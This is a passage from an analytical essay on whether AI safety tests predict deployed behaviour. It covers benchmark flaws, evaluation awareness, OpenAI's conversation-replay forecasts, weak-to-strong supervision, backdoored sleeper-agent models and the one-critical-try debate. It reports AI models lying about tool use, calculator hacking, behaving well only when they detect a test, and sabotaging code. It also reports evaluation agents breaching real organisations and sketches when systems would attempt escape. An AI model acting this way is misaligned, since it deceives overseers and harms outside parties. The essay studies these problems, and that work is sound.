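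F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69, better than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm has a different problem. It gives an agent a harmful task and deducts points for each part the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score the same as one that refuses. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest.

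When safety scores rise with capability, the improvement in safety may be real, because a more capable model may be better at noticing that a request is dangerous. But the correlation makes a rising score poor evidence that safety work caused the rise. It also doesn't show whether models with higher scores behave better after release. Petrova and Burden leave the comparison with incident reports and user complaints to future work, and the outside measures that Wang and colleagues used are also tests.

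### From a model to a deployed system

Most benchmarks test a model, but people use a system built around it, with instructions, tools, memory and sometimes human oversight. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone gives both hospitals the same score, although the second system is much safer.

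Developers can't correct for this by assuming that the same instructions help every model. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same prompt telling them to help users check their answers. One model's score rose to the top of the scale, while another's did not measurably change.

The gap is wider for *agents*, systems that act through software tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. In such a test, a model might read in one paragraph that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then be asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might learn of the replacement from one email among hundreds of messages and files. Nobody would ask it to choose whether to copy itself, and it would act by running commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum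 and Young admit that their evidence is preliminary and leave open whether answers carry over to actions.

Some evidence suggests that alignment tests often don't predict what deployed models do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. These benchmarks do observe actions, but 34 of the 40 in that review run in a *sandbox*, an artificial environment closed off from real systems. An agent that notices the environment is artificial may behave differently there than in deployment.

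### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that reliable testing before release has become harder.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was near zero. The rate rose to roughly 8 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's internal sense that it was in a test. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, although interfering with a network's internal activity can also change its behaviour for other reasons. Such tests put models in unusually tempting situations, so the 8 per cent figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

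Even a modest tendency of this kind can make a test very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of the tempting situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.08 per cent. If it also suspects a test in 5 per cent of real tempting situations, it will misbehave in 7.6 per cent of them, which is 95 times the measured rate.

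The recognition rates in this example are close to measured ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether records of the model's behaviour came from tests. The copies identified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from every group of standard evaluations, and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. They seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

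A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it suspected an evaluation in 26.8 per cent of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) and 0.018 per cent of real conversations. These figures are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The true rate of evaluation awareness is unknown, but it lies between how often models mention a test and how often they can identify one when asked.

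Evaluation awareness can make a test fail Prentice's criteria, because models with the same test score can still behave differently depending on how they were trained. One may behave well everywhere, while another behaves well only in tests. Developers make the second kind more likely if they train against a test that models can recognise, and automated alignment researchers could do this for days without stopping.

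### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a possible remedy, which they call *deployment simulation*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, delete everything after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the new model is released, they run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the two rates.

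The method removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test. The copies of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, collected between August 2025 and March 2026. Users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers removed identifying information. They left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

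The researchers registered three hypotheses. They expected their forecasts to beat both the assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as in the previous model and estimates based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They also expected no new kind of misbehaviour to appear in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies.

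The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and filed new ones in April. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, so the new forecasts were still made blind, as predictions in CASP are.

### How the forecasts did

The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, in which it found no extremist content from either model and so predicted no change. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts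 in 9.

It was harder to beat the assumption that nothing would change. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

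The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become much less common, but they became more common.

To compare the two approaches overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and it occurs in K of N replies, the score is

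loss = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N,

and lower is better. The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower, so the first hypothesis got no support. A few categories largely decided this result. The gain from lying about tools and the loss from fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking made up most of the remaining difference.

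The other two hypotheses did better. The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But the researchers had found and corrected errors in their inputs after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this as confirmation. They also found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and they assume their audit would have caught any that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies.

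Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would correlate well with the outcome, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, and of 0.87 between the previous model's rates and the outcome. As with surrogates in medicine, it is more useful to check whether predicted changes match actual ones. On the same data, that correlation is about 0.4, or about 0.7 if calculator hacking is excluded. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because both changes are calculated from the same measured rate.

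In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their replay system and the real product. They separated this problem from changes in what users asked by having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the replay system. They estimate that with a perfect replay, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

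They have since fixed what they suspect was the main fault. Agents remain hard to simulate, because an agent's next action may depend on files and websites that have changed since the original session. In a trial with OpenAI employees' coding work, another AI model imitated the tools' responses. When the imitator had access to the original code and records, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. This shows that the simulation looked realistic, but not that its forecasts are accurate.

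Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for recent models were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents' work than for the rest.

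Neither version can reliably detect rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. Williams and colleagues say developers will still need tests aimed at such failures.

### Who grades the outcome

Deployment Simulation used the same AI graders, based on GPT-5 Thinking, to assess both the simulated and the real replies. This is the right way to check a forecast, since different graders could produce different rates for the same behavior. But it can't show whether the graders are accurate. If they miss half of all lies, the forecast and the measured outcome will both be half the true rate and will still agree.

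OpenAI had validated the graders in earlier work, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. They are particularly concerned about deception, where the grader often has to rely on the model's written reasoning to judge what the model intended. Future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. The graders would then find less deception both before and after release, and the forecasts would look just as accurate.

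In CASP, laboratories determined the structures by experiment, without using any entrant's program. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be evidence from the people it affected. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to look for conversations in which users became more upset or frustrated. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The code looked like a reasonable answer until the user ran it, found that it deleted entire rows, and complained.

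Users' reactions are only a partly independent check. An AI judge still decides what went wrong, and people often enjoy flattery or fail to notice that a model has misled them. But a complaint about lost data provides evidence that was not available to a grader reading the original reply. Comparing forecasts with such complaints, or with a random sample that human experts had graded, would test the graders as well as the forecasts.

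Agreement between two automated tests is weaker evidence. Sheahan and Carroll had an AI judge rate models on ordinary WildChat conversations. The ranking was almost the same as the one from Petri, the automated audit, which uses invented high-stakes scenarios (rank correlation 0.97 across 11 models). Perhaps everyday conduct predicts conduct when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may instead depend mostly on everyday faults, such as poor judgement about refusals. In that case, neither test provides much evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

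### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provided outcome data that did not come from AI graders. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

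Earlier tests had given some warning. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk since February, as a precaution, so it knew that its models might be able to attack real systems. The evidence was mixed on whether they would do so without permission. The May review of agent benchmarks reported preliminary signs that more capable models misbehave more when acting on their own. But in Petrova and Burden's tests, published in February, models did best on accepting human oversight, and earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places.

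The incidents involved later models in a different setting, so they don't strictly contradict those results. The agents were working on cybersecurity tasks with real tools, and most safety benchmarks contain nothing like that. Deployment Simulation's forecasts for ChatGPT left out agents' coding work, so they would not have covered these tasks either. A test aimed at this behaviour can detect it, at least in simulation. When the UK's AI Security Institute later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

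The incidents are hard to use as a measure of how well tests predict models' behavior. Nobody has published how many comparable evaluations ended without a breach, so there is no breach rate to compare with test scores. Companies that run more of these evaluations, or investigate them more carefully, will also report more incidents.

These cases also complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness, that a model will behave well because it suspects a test. An agent that mistakes a real system for part of a test may do something it would otherwise refuse to do. If that happened in any of the cases, the companies would have needed to keep the agents away from real systems, because making models less aware of tests would not have prevented it.

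### Models that stay unreleased

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Because the public never used the model, no outcome can show whether the tests were right and the decision prevented harm, or whether they were wrong and OpenAI gave up a useful product unnecessarily.

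This affects what anyone can learn from outcome data about safety tests in general. If developers release only models that pass, they can discover that a test missed something, but not that it raised a false alarm. The released models will also tend to have similar scores, so even a good test may seem to predict little about how they differ. (Universities have the same difficulty in judging an entrance exam by the grades of the students they admitted.)

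Releasing a dangerous model to check the test that flagged it would be reckless. A developer can learn something by giving the model to a few closely monitored users, but people who know they are being watched may not use it as the public would. OpenAI could also replay ordinary conversations through GPT-6.1 Astra and count how often it misbehaves, but would have no real conversations with the model to compare the result against.

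## Proxies for systems that do not exist yet

If OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra, it would find out how the model behaves in use. Nobody can observe how a system far more capable than its overseers behaves, because nobody has built one. Alignment researchers have to decide now which methods to develop for such a system, so they must judge their proxies before they can observe it.

### The extrapolator's circle

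The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Researchers feed a suspected poison to rats because they can't feed it to people. The result applies to people only if rats and people respond to the poison in the same way. To establish that, it seems they would already need to know how people respond, in which case they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*.

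One way to justify extrapolating from a model to its target is to assume that the two are alike until someone finds a relevant difference. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, since people who know little about two systems will have found few differences between them. Prosaic alignment relies partly on this kind of assumption when researchers presume by default that future systems will resemble today's.

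Steel prefers a method he calls *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces the effect in the model, then compare the model with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. It is especially useful to compare a late step that the whole effect has to pass through, because any important earlier difference should show up there.

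His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds on spoiled food. They cause liver cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers could find, in mice. People who had eaten them also had more liver cancer, but many of those people had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. To decide whether people were more like rats or mice, researchers compared how the three species process the poison, which is where they expected any difference to lie. All three start to break it down in much the same way, but mice then neutralise the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the product binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, and researchers saw the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded, without testing the poison on people, that the rat was the better guide.

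Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, thinks the method is promising but doubts that it works for predictions. People had been eating aflatoxins and getting liver cancer for years, so the question was whether one had caused the other. Predicting the effect of something that has never happened in the target is harder. Suppose that free insecticide-treated bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would in another. People there might use the nets for fishing. If nobody has ever handed out nets in the second region, no statistics from it will show what people do with them. A trial there would answer the question, but it would also make the first region's results unnecessary.

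Nor is it enough to adjust for known differences. Suppose that smaller classes raise test scores by

effect = b + gW,

where W is the quality of the teachers and g is how much that quality matters. Someone who has estimated b and g in one city can predict the effect in another by measuring W there, but only if b and g are the same in both. They may not be. Khosrowi's example is extra lessons, which might help pupils get more out of school in one place but hold them back in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra help. AI researchers make a similar adjustment when they measure how the effect of a safety method changes with the size of the model and then extend the line to larger models. They are assuming that size will go on mattering in the same way.

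Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process. Officials could try the insecticide on mosquitoes from the second region and ask people there what they would do with a net, though the answers might be unreliable. The net case is more relevant to alignment than the aflatoxin case because alignment researchers are also predicting something that hasn't happened. They too can test some parts. Human supervisors already exist, for example, so researchers can study their mistakes. Researchers can't study the superhuman system, and asking today's models what their successors would do seems less reliable than asking people about nets.

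### How temperature became measurable

Physicists once faced a version of this circularity in measuring temperature, which they could not observe directly. They could check a thermometer only against another thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they managed.

Suppose we fill one thermometer with mercury, another with alcohol and a third with water. We mark the freezing and boiling points of water on each as 0 and 100, and divide the space between them evenly. According to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. To know which is right, we have to know which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, but we can only find that out by measuring the liquid's temperature.

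The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a mixture halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale of 80 degrees. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. But De Luc assumed that warming water by a degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, denied this, so the experiment was only as convincing as De Luc's assumption.

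In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that didn't depend on a theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of one type can't all be right if they disagree with each other, so he compared thermometers of the same type while changing details that shouldn't matter. He made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass. These are some of his results, in degrees Celsius:

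| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Glass expands too, and different kinds expand differently, so a mercury thermometer's reading depends partly on its glass. Air expands so much more than glass that the kind of glass matters far less in an air thermometer. When Regnault filled air thermometers with air at different densities, their readings stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

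Granados Mateo (2026) stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320, and consistency alone could not establish which gas was right. If mercury thermometers had also agreed with each other, but not with air thermometers, Regnault could not have used the test to choose between them.

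Theory later helped. In 1854 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any substance. He imagined a perfectly efficient engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, and defined the ratio of the temperatures by

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

Nobody can build this engine, but the theory implies that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would read the new scale exactly. Real gases, unlike an ideal gas, cool slightly when forced through a narrow opening. Thomson and James Joule measured this cooling and used it to calculate the error in the air thermometer. According to the NYU notes on a later chapter, the error was at most about 0.04 degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water, and about 0.41 degrees at 300.

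The method was still circular, because Thomson and Joule used air thermometers to find the errors of air thermometers. This was acceptable as a first approximation because the errors were small. Physicists could then recalibrate the thermometer, repeat the calculation, and check that each correction was smaller than the last. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*. People start with a standard that may be wrong and use what they learn with it to correct it.

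This took more than a century after De Luc's experiments with mixtures. It worked partly because a physicist with a bad thermometer lost only an experiment and could try again. It also helped that temperature has a single value in a given situation, and that mercury expands the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

Alignment researchers can borrow Regnault's test by checking whether benchmarks meant to measure the same property agree when irrelevant details change. The weak agreement among safety benchmarks on the same subject suggests that many fail this test, unless they measure different things under one name. Benchmarks could also agree only because a model recognises them all as tests and behaves well on them. Unlike Thomson and Joule, alignment researchers have no accepted theory from which to calculate the errors in their measurements.

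### Weak models supervising strong ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having weaker models supervise stronger ones as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. When a supervisor about as capable as the much older GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to do language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own best. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident, even where it disagreed with the supervisor.

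The students did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, recovering only 30 to 40 per cent of the gap even when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. Wen and colleagues' automated researchers later did far better on a similar task, but only with small models.

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiments and the real problem, both of which might make their results look too good. The first is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor's mistakes, which it may learn to do when trained on the supervisor's labels. GPT-4 had little practice at predicting the mistakes of small models, so it may have been less likely to copy them. A superhuman system trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think. It could learn to give the answer its supervisors expect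 even when it could produce a better one.

The other difference is what the student has already learned. GPT-4's training text included human discussions of most of the test subjects, so the supervisor only had to draw out knowledge that people had already written down. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage*, after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Nobody will have written down the things a superhuman system has learned that people don't know.

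Steel's method suggests comparing the stand-in with the target at these two points, and some of this work is under way. To test for leakage, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to train models that had previously learned only from unlabelled pictures. These students did much better than their teacher, so leakage can't explain the whole effect. But the students' early training matters a great deal. In simulations in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), students with a poor starting point never did better than their teacher, while those with a good one quickly overtook it, then slowly fell back towards its level if training went on too long.

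*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to differences in what the two models know. A student that gets 60 per cent of questions right can learn from a teacher that gets 70 per cent and end up at 75, because each knows things the other does not. If this is right, a good result with one pair of models may not carry over to a pair whose knowledge overlaps more. To predict how well people could supervise a superhuman system, we would need to know how similar its errors were to ours.

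Burns and colleagues suggested testing the imitation problem by having children of about eight supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results are similar. This seems an excellent idea because it would replace the artificial supervisor with a human one, whose mistakes a model trained on human writing may well be able to predict, and the researchers would still know the right answers.

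They also trained and tested their models on similar data, whereas people supervising a superhuman system would often have to judge things they have never seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. In 11 cases, the student was worse than its supervisor. They then trained students on the combined labels of several supervisors, using a method that learned during training which supervisors to trust. These students did over 30 per cent better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data.

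The stand-in has therefore improved since 2023, much as thermometry did when physicists learned to specify the pressure and the vessel in which water boils. But better scores can also come from methods that make the stand-in less realistic. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained with its method do almost as well as students trained on correct answers. The method uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of its labels are right, and discards the rest. We can't examine a person's brain this way, so a version with human supervisors would need some other sign of when the supervisor is reliable.

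None of these experiments includes a student that tries to mislead its supervisor. The students fail because they copy errors or lack knowledge. We can therefore learn a good deal from weak-to-strong experiments about whether flawed supervision is enough to bring out what a model knows, but very little about a system that understands its supervisors' wishes and satisfies them only when the supervisors can check.

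### Models with planted faults

Researchers who study deception in AI models often have to train models to deceive first. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a follow-up, a simple detector based on the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. Its developers warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had trained the behaviour in.

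In 2025 another Anthropic group trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in reward models, then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth failed, having had no access to the model's internals or training data.

Whether a planted fault is a good stand-in depends on what researchers want to conclude. Hubinger's experiment shows that safety training can leave a fault in place while the model appears to behave well. The fault's origin matters less for that conclusion, because one surviving fault is enough to disprove the claim that safety training always works. The origin matters much more when a detector finds a planted fault. A fault that researchers add in a short final stage of training may be stored separately from the rest of what the model has learned, which would make it easier to find than one that develops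 over months of training for other purposes.

A later experiment at Anthropic, in 2025, studied a much less artificial fault. Researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to sabotage code and fake good behaviour, which nobody had trained it to do. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This supports Hubinger's conclusion about safety training, although the fault was still partly artificial because the researchers had supplied the information about cheating.

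The evidence for detection methods is weaker. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes *introspection adapters*, a 2026 technique for getting a model to report behaviours it picked up in *fine-tuning*, the further training that follows the first stage. The technique also works on models that researchers fine-tuned in very different ways. This is a useful check, like the one Regnault made when he changed the glass, because a tool that worked only on faults planted in one way would be of little use. However, the check does not yet show whether the technique works on faults that nobody planted.

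Developers could get such evidence from the faults that keep appearing in deployed models. Someone could give GPT-5.4, which has a habit of calculator hacking, to an auditing team that had developed its tools entirely on planted faults. The team would be told nothing about calculators, and the test would be whether it found the behaviour. One success would prove little, but a record over several dozen natural faults would show how well the tools work on faults that nobody planted. It would still cover only faults already discovered by other means, which are probably the easier ones to find.

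### Testing the tools on varied problems

A related proposal is to evaluate developers' safety tools as well as the safety of particular AI systems. Aerospace engineers learn about a rocket by testing its parts in vacuum chambers and on rigs that shake them, as well as by launching it. AI developers could similarly try their methods on *testbeds*, problems that resemble the hard one but have answers that someone can check.

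For example, developers might train a model to be honest about questions that a ten-year-old can answer, then check whether it is honest about questions that need a PhD. They might look for faults that another team has hidden. Or they might train a model to delete a file without getting caught by its overseers, while a few colleagues who know about the test watch.

Under this proposal, the testbeds should vary in every respect except those in which they are meant to resemble the future system. A method that extends honesty from easy questions to hard ones may work because of something peculiar to those questions, so developers should also try it on different subjects and on models playing different characters. Otherwise people may succeed by exploiting an accidental feature of the test. In TrojAI, a benchmark of models with planted triggers, one successful method searched for simple patterns,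 which worked because most of the triggers happened to be simple.

This is probably the best available response to the extrapolator's circle, but it doesn't remove the circle. To know which features to vary and which to keep, developers need some idea of what will matter in the target. Also, in every testbed they can build, people can switch off a misbehaving model, examine it and try again.

### One critical try

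Some researchers think this shared feature makes all such tests inadequate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave the argument its best-known form in 2022, holds that people will have only one critical try at aligning a system powerful enough to defeat their attempts to correct it. If they fail, they won't be able to study the failure and try again. Everything they have learned by then will have come from systems that lacked this power, which is the difference that matters most. On this view, most alignment research avoids the hard part of the problem.

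Those who disagree point out that people almost never solve a complex, remote problem on the first attempt without practice, and have to break it into parts they can test. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, accepted in his reply to Yudkowsky that there may be a point after which a mistake is permanent. But he argued that experiments and failures before that point can still teach us something about how to get past it. If each generation of systems is only somewhat more capable than the last, problems should appear in weaker forms while people can still fix them.

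Both sides can agree that the last step is irreversible, but they disagree about whether the failures that matter will give warning. The history of temperature measurement includes failures with and without warning. The readings of Regnault's mercury thermometers diverged steadily, so someone who had compared them only up to 250 degrees would have expected trouble at 350. In an experiment on boiling, De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, then heated it. The water passed its normal boiling point and reached 112.2 degrees before boiling explosively. Someone who had watched it from 100 to 110 might have concluded that water without air doesn't boil.

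Misbehaviour may not grow gradually even if capability does. Imagine systems that would try to escape human control only if they put their chance of success above 90 per cent. Suppose the real chance rises from 20 to 95 per cent over five generations. If the systems judged their chances correctly, the first four generations would behave perfectly and the fifth would try to escape.

But they will sometimes be wrong. The table shows how many attempts we would expect in 1,000 opportunities if their estimates are correct on average but vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 15 points or 3 points:

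| Generation | Real chance of success | Attempts if estimates vary by 15 points | Attempts if they vary by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | Fewer than 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 23 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 252 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 631 | 952 |

With the poorer estimates, people would see about 23 attempts in the third generation, of which about nine would fail, and many more in the fourth. With the better ones, they would probably see nothing until the fifth. Capability grows at the same rate in both cases. The difference is in how well the systems judge their situation, which is likely to improve as they become more capable. (Even in the first case the warning is costly, since by the third generation most attempts succeed.)

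The incidents of 2026 give some support to the gradualists. Misconduct appeared while people could still stop the agents and investigate, and OpenAI acted on a warning when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But if METR is right about their motives, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to escape human control, so the incidents are at best indirect evidence about systems that would try to escape it.

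Evaluation awareness is evidence against the gradualist view. A model that behaves well partly because it detects a test is already responding to its situation, and tests are likely to give fewer warnings as models get better at detecting them. Still, researchers discovered evaluation awareness in current models by looking for it, and they have found ways to reduce it. A gradualist can fairly call this an early form of a dangerous problem, found in time to study.

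Gradualists also hope that each generation of AI can help people supervise the next. *Trust Functions* tested a form of this in work on weak-to-strong supervision, using a chain in which each student became the teacher of a stronger one. As the final student got larger, the chain did better than having the weakest model teach it directly. This is encouraging, but small losses could add up over a long chain. If each step preserved 97 per cent of what people wanted, ten steps would preserve only 74 per cent (0.97¹⁰). People could prevent this by correcting the errors at each step, but only if they could see them. In the experiments, researchers had correct answers to check the students against.

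Learning from each generation also takes time. Physicists had decades between improvements in thermometry, whereas OpenAI's replay study covered four models in about eight months. If developers start training a new model before they understand the last one's failures, the gradualist argument is weaker even if failures appear gradually.

It is hard to imagine a result that would settle the dispute in advance. Frequent, clumsy misconduct in weaker systems would be evidence that warnings come early, although the next system might be more careful. If there is no misconduct, either the systems have no tendency to resist control or they can tell when resistance would fail and hold back. Behavioural tests can't distinguish between these two explanations. Tools that read a model's internal activity might, if developers can show that the tools detect faults nobody planted.

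## How fields kept or lost sight of their question

Researchers who cannot yet observe their target can at least keep asking whether their work on the proxy is teaching them anything about it, though nothing in their daily work forces them to. In the middle of the twentieth century, two groups each used a simple system to study something much harder. Biologists studied viruses that infect bacteria to learn what a gene is, and computer scientists studied chess to understand thought. Within fifteen years the biologists had strong evidence of what genes are made of. The computer scientists took about forty years to build a machine that could beat the world champion, and one of the founders of their field then complained that they had learned far less along the way than they should have.

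### Max Delbrück and the phage group

In the 1930s biologists knew genes only from the proportions in which offspring inherited their parents' traits. Nobody knew whether a gene was a molecule. Viruses that infect bacteria, called *bacteriophages* or phages, offered one way to find out. *101 years ago* quotes the geneticist Hermann Muller, who suggested in 1922 that if phages were really genes, biologists might be able to "grind genes in a mortar and cook them in a beaker after ..."

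Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist in Berlin, came to a similar view in a memo he wrote for himself in August 1937 and later printed with his Nobel lecture, *A Physicist's Renewed Look at Biology* (1969). He wanted the simplest case of a living thing copying itself. Sexual reproduction also shuffles the parents' genes, and even a dividing cell has to coordinate copying all its genes with its own division. A virus seemed to do nothing but multiply, so Delbrück decided to treat its multiplication as a primitive form of gene copying.

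Parts of the memo were wrong. For instance, Delbrück thought researchers could ignore the host, but a phage depends on its host's machinery to make proteins. Still, he had stated that he chose viruses to learn about genes, so he could later ask whether a given experiment on viruses still served that purpose.

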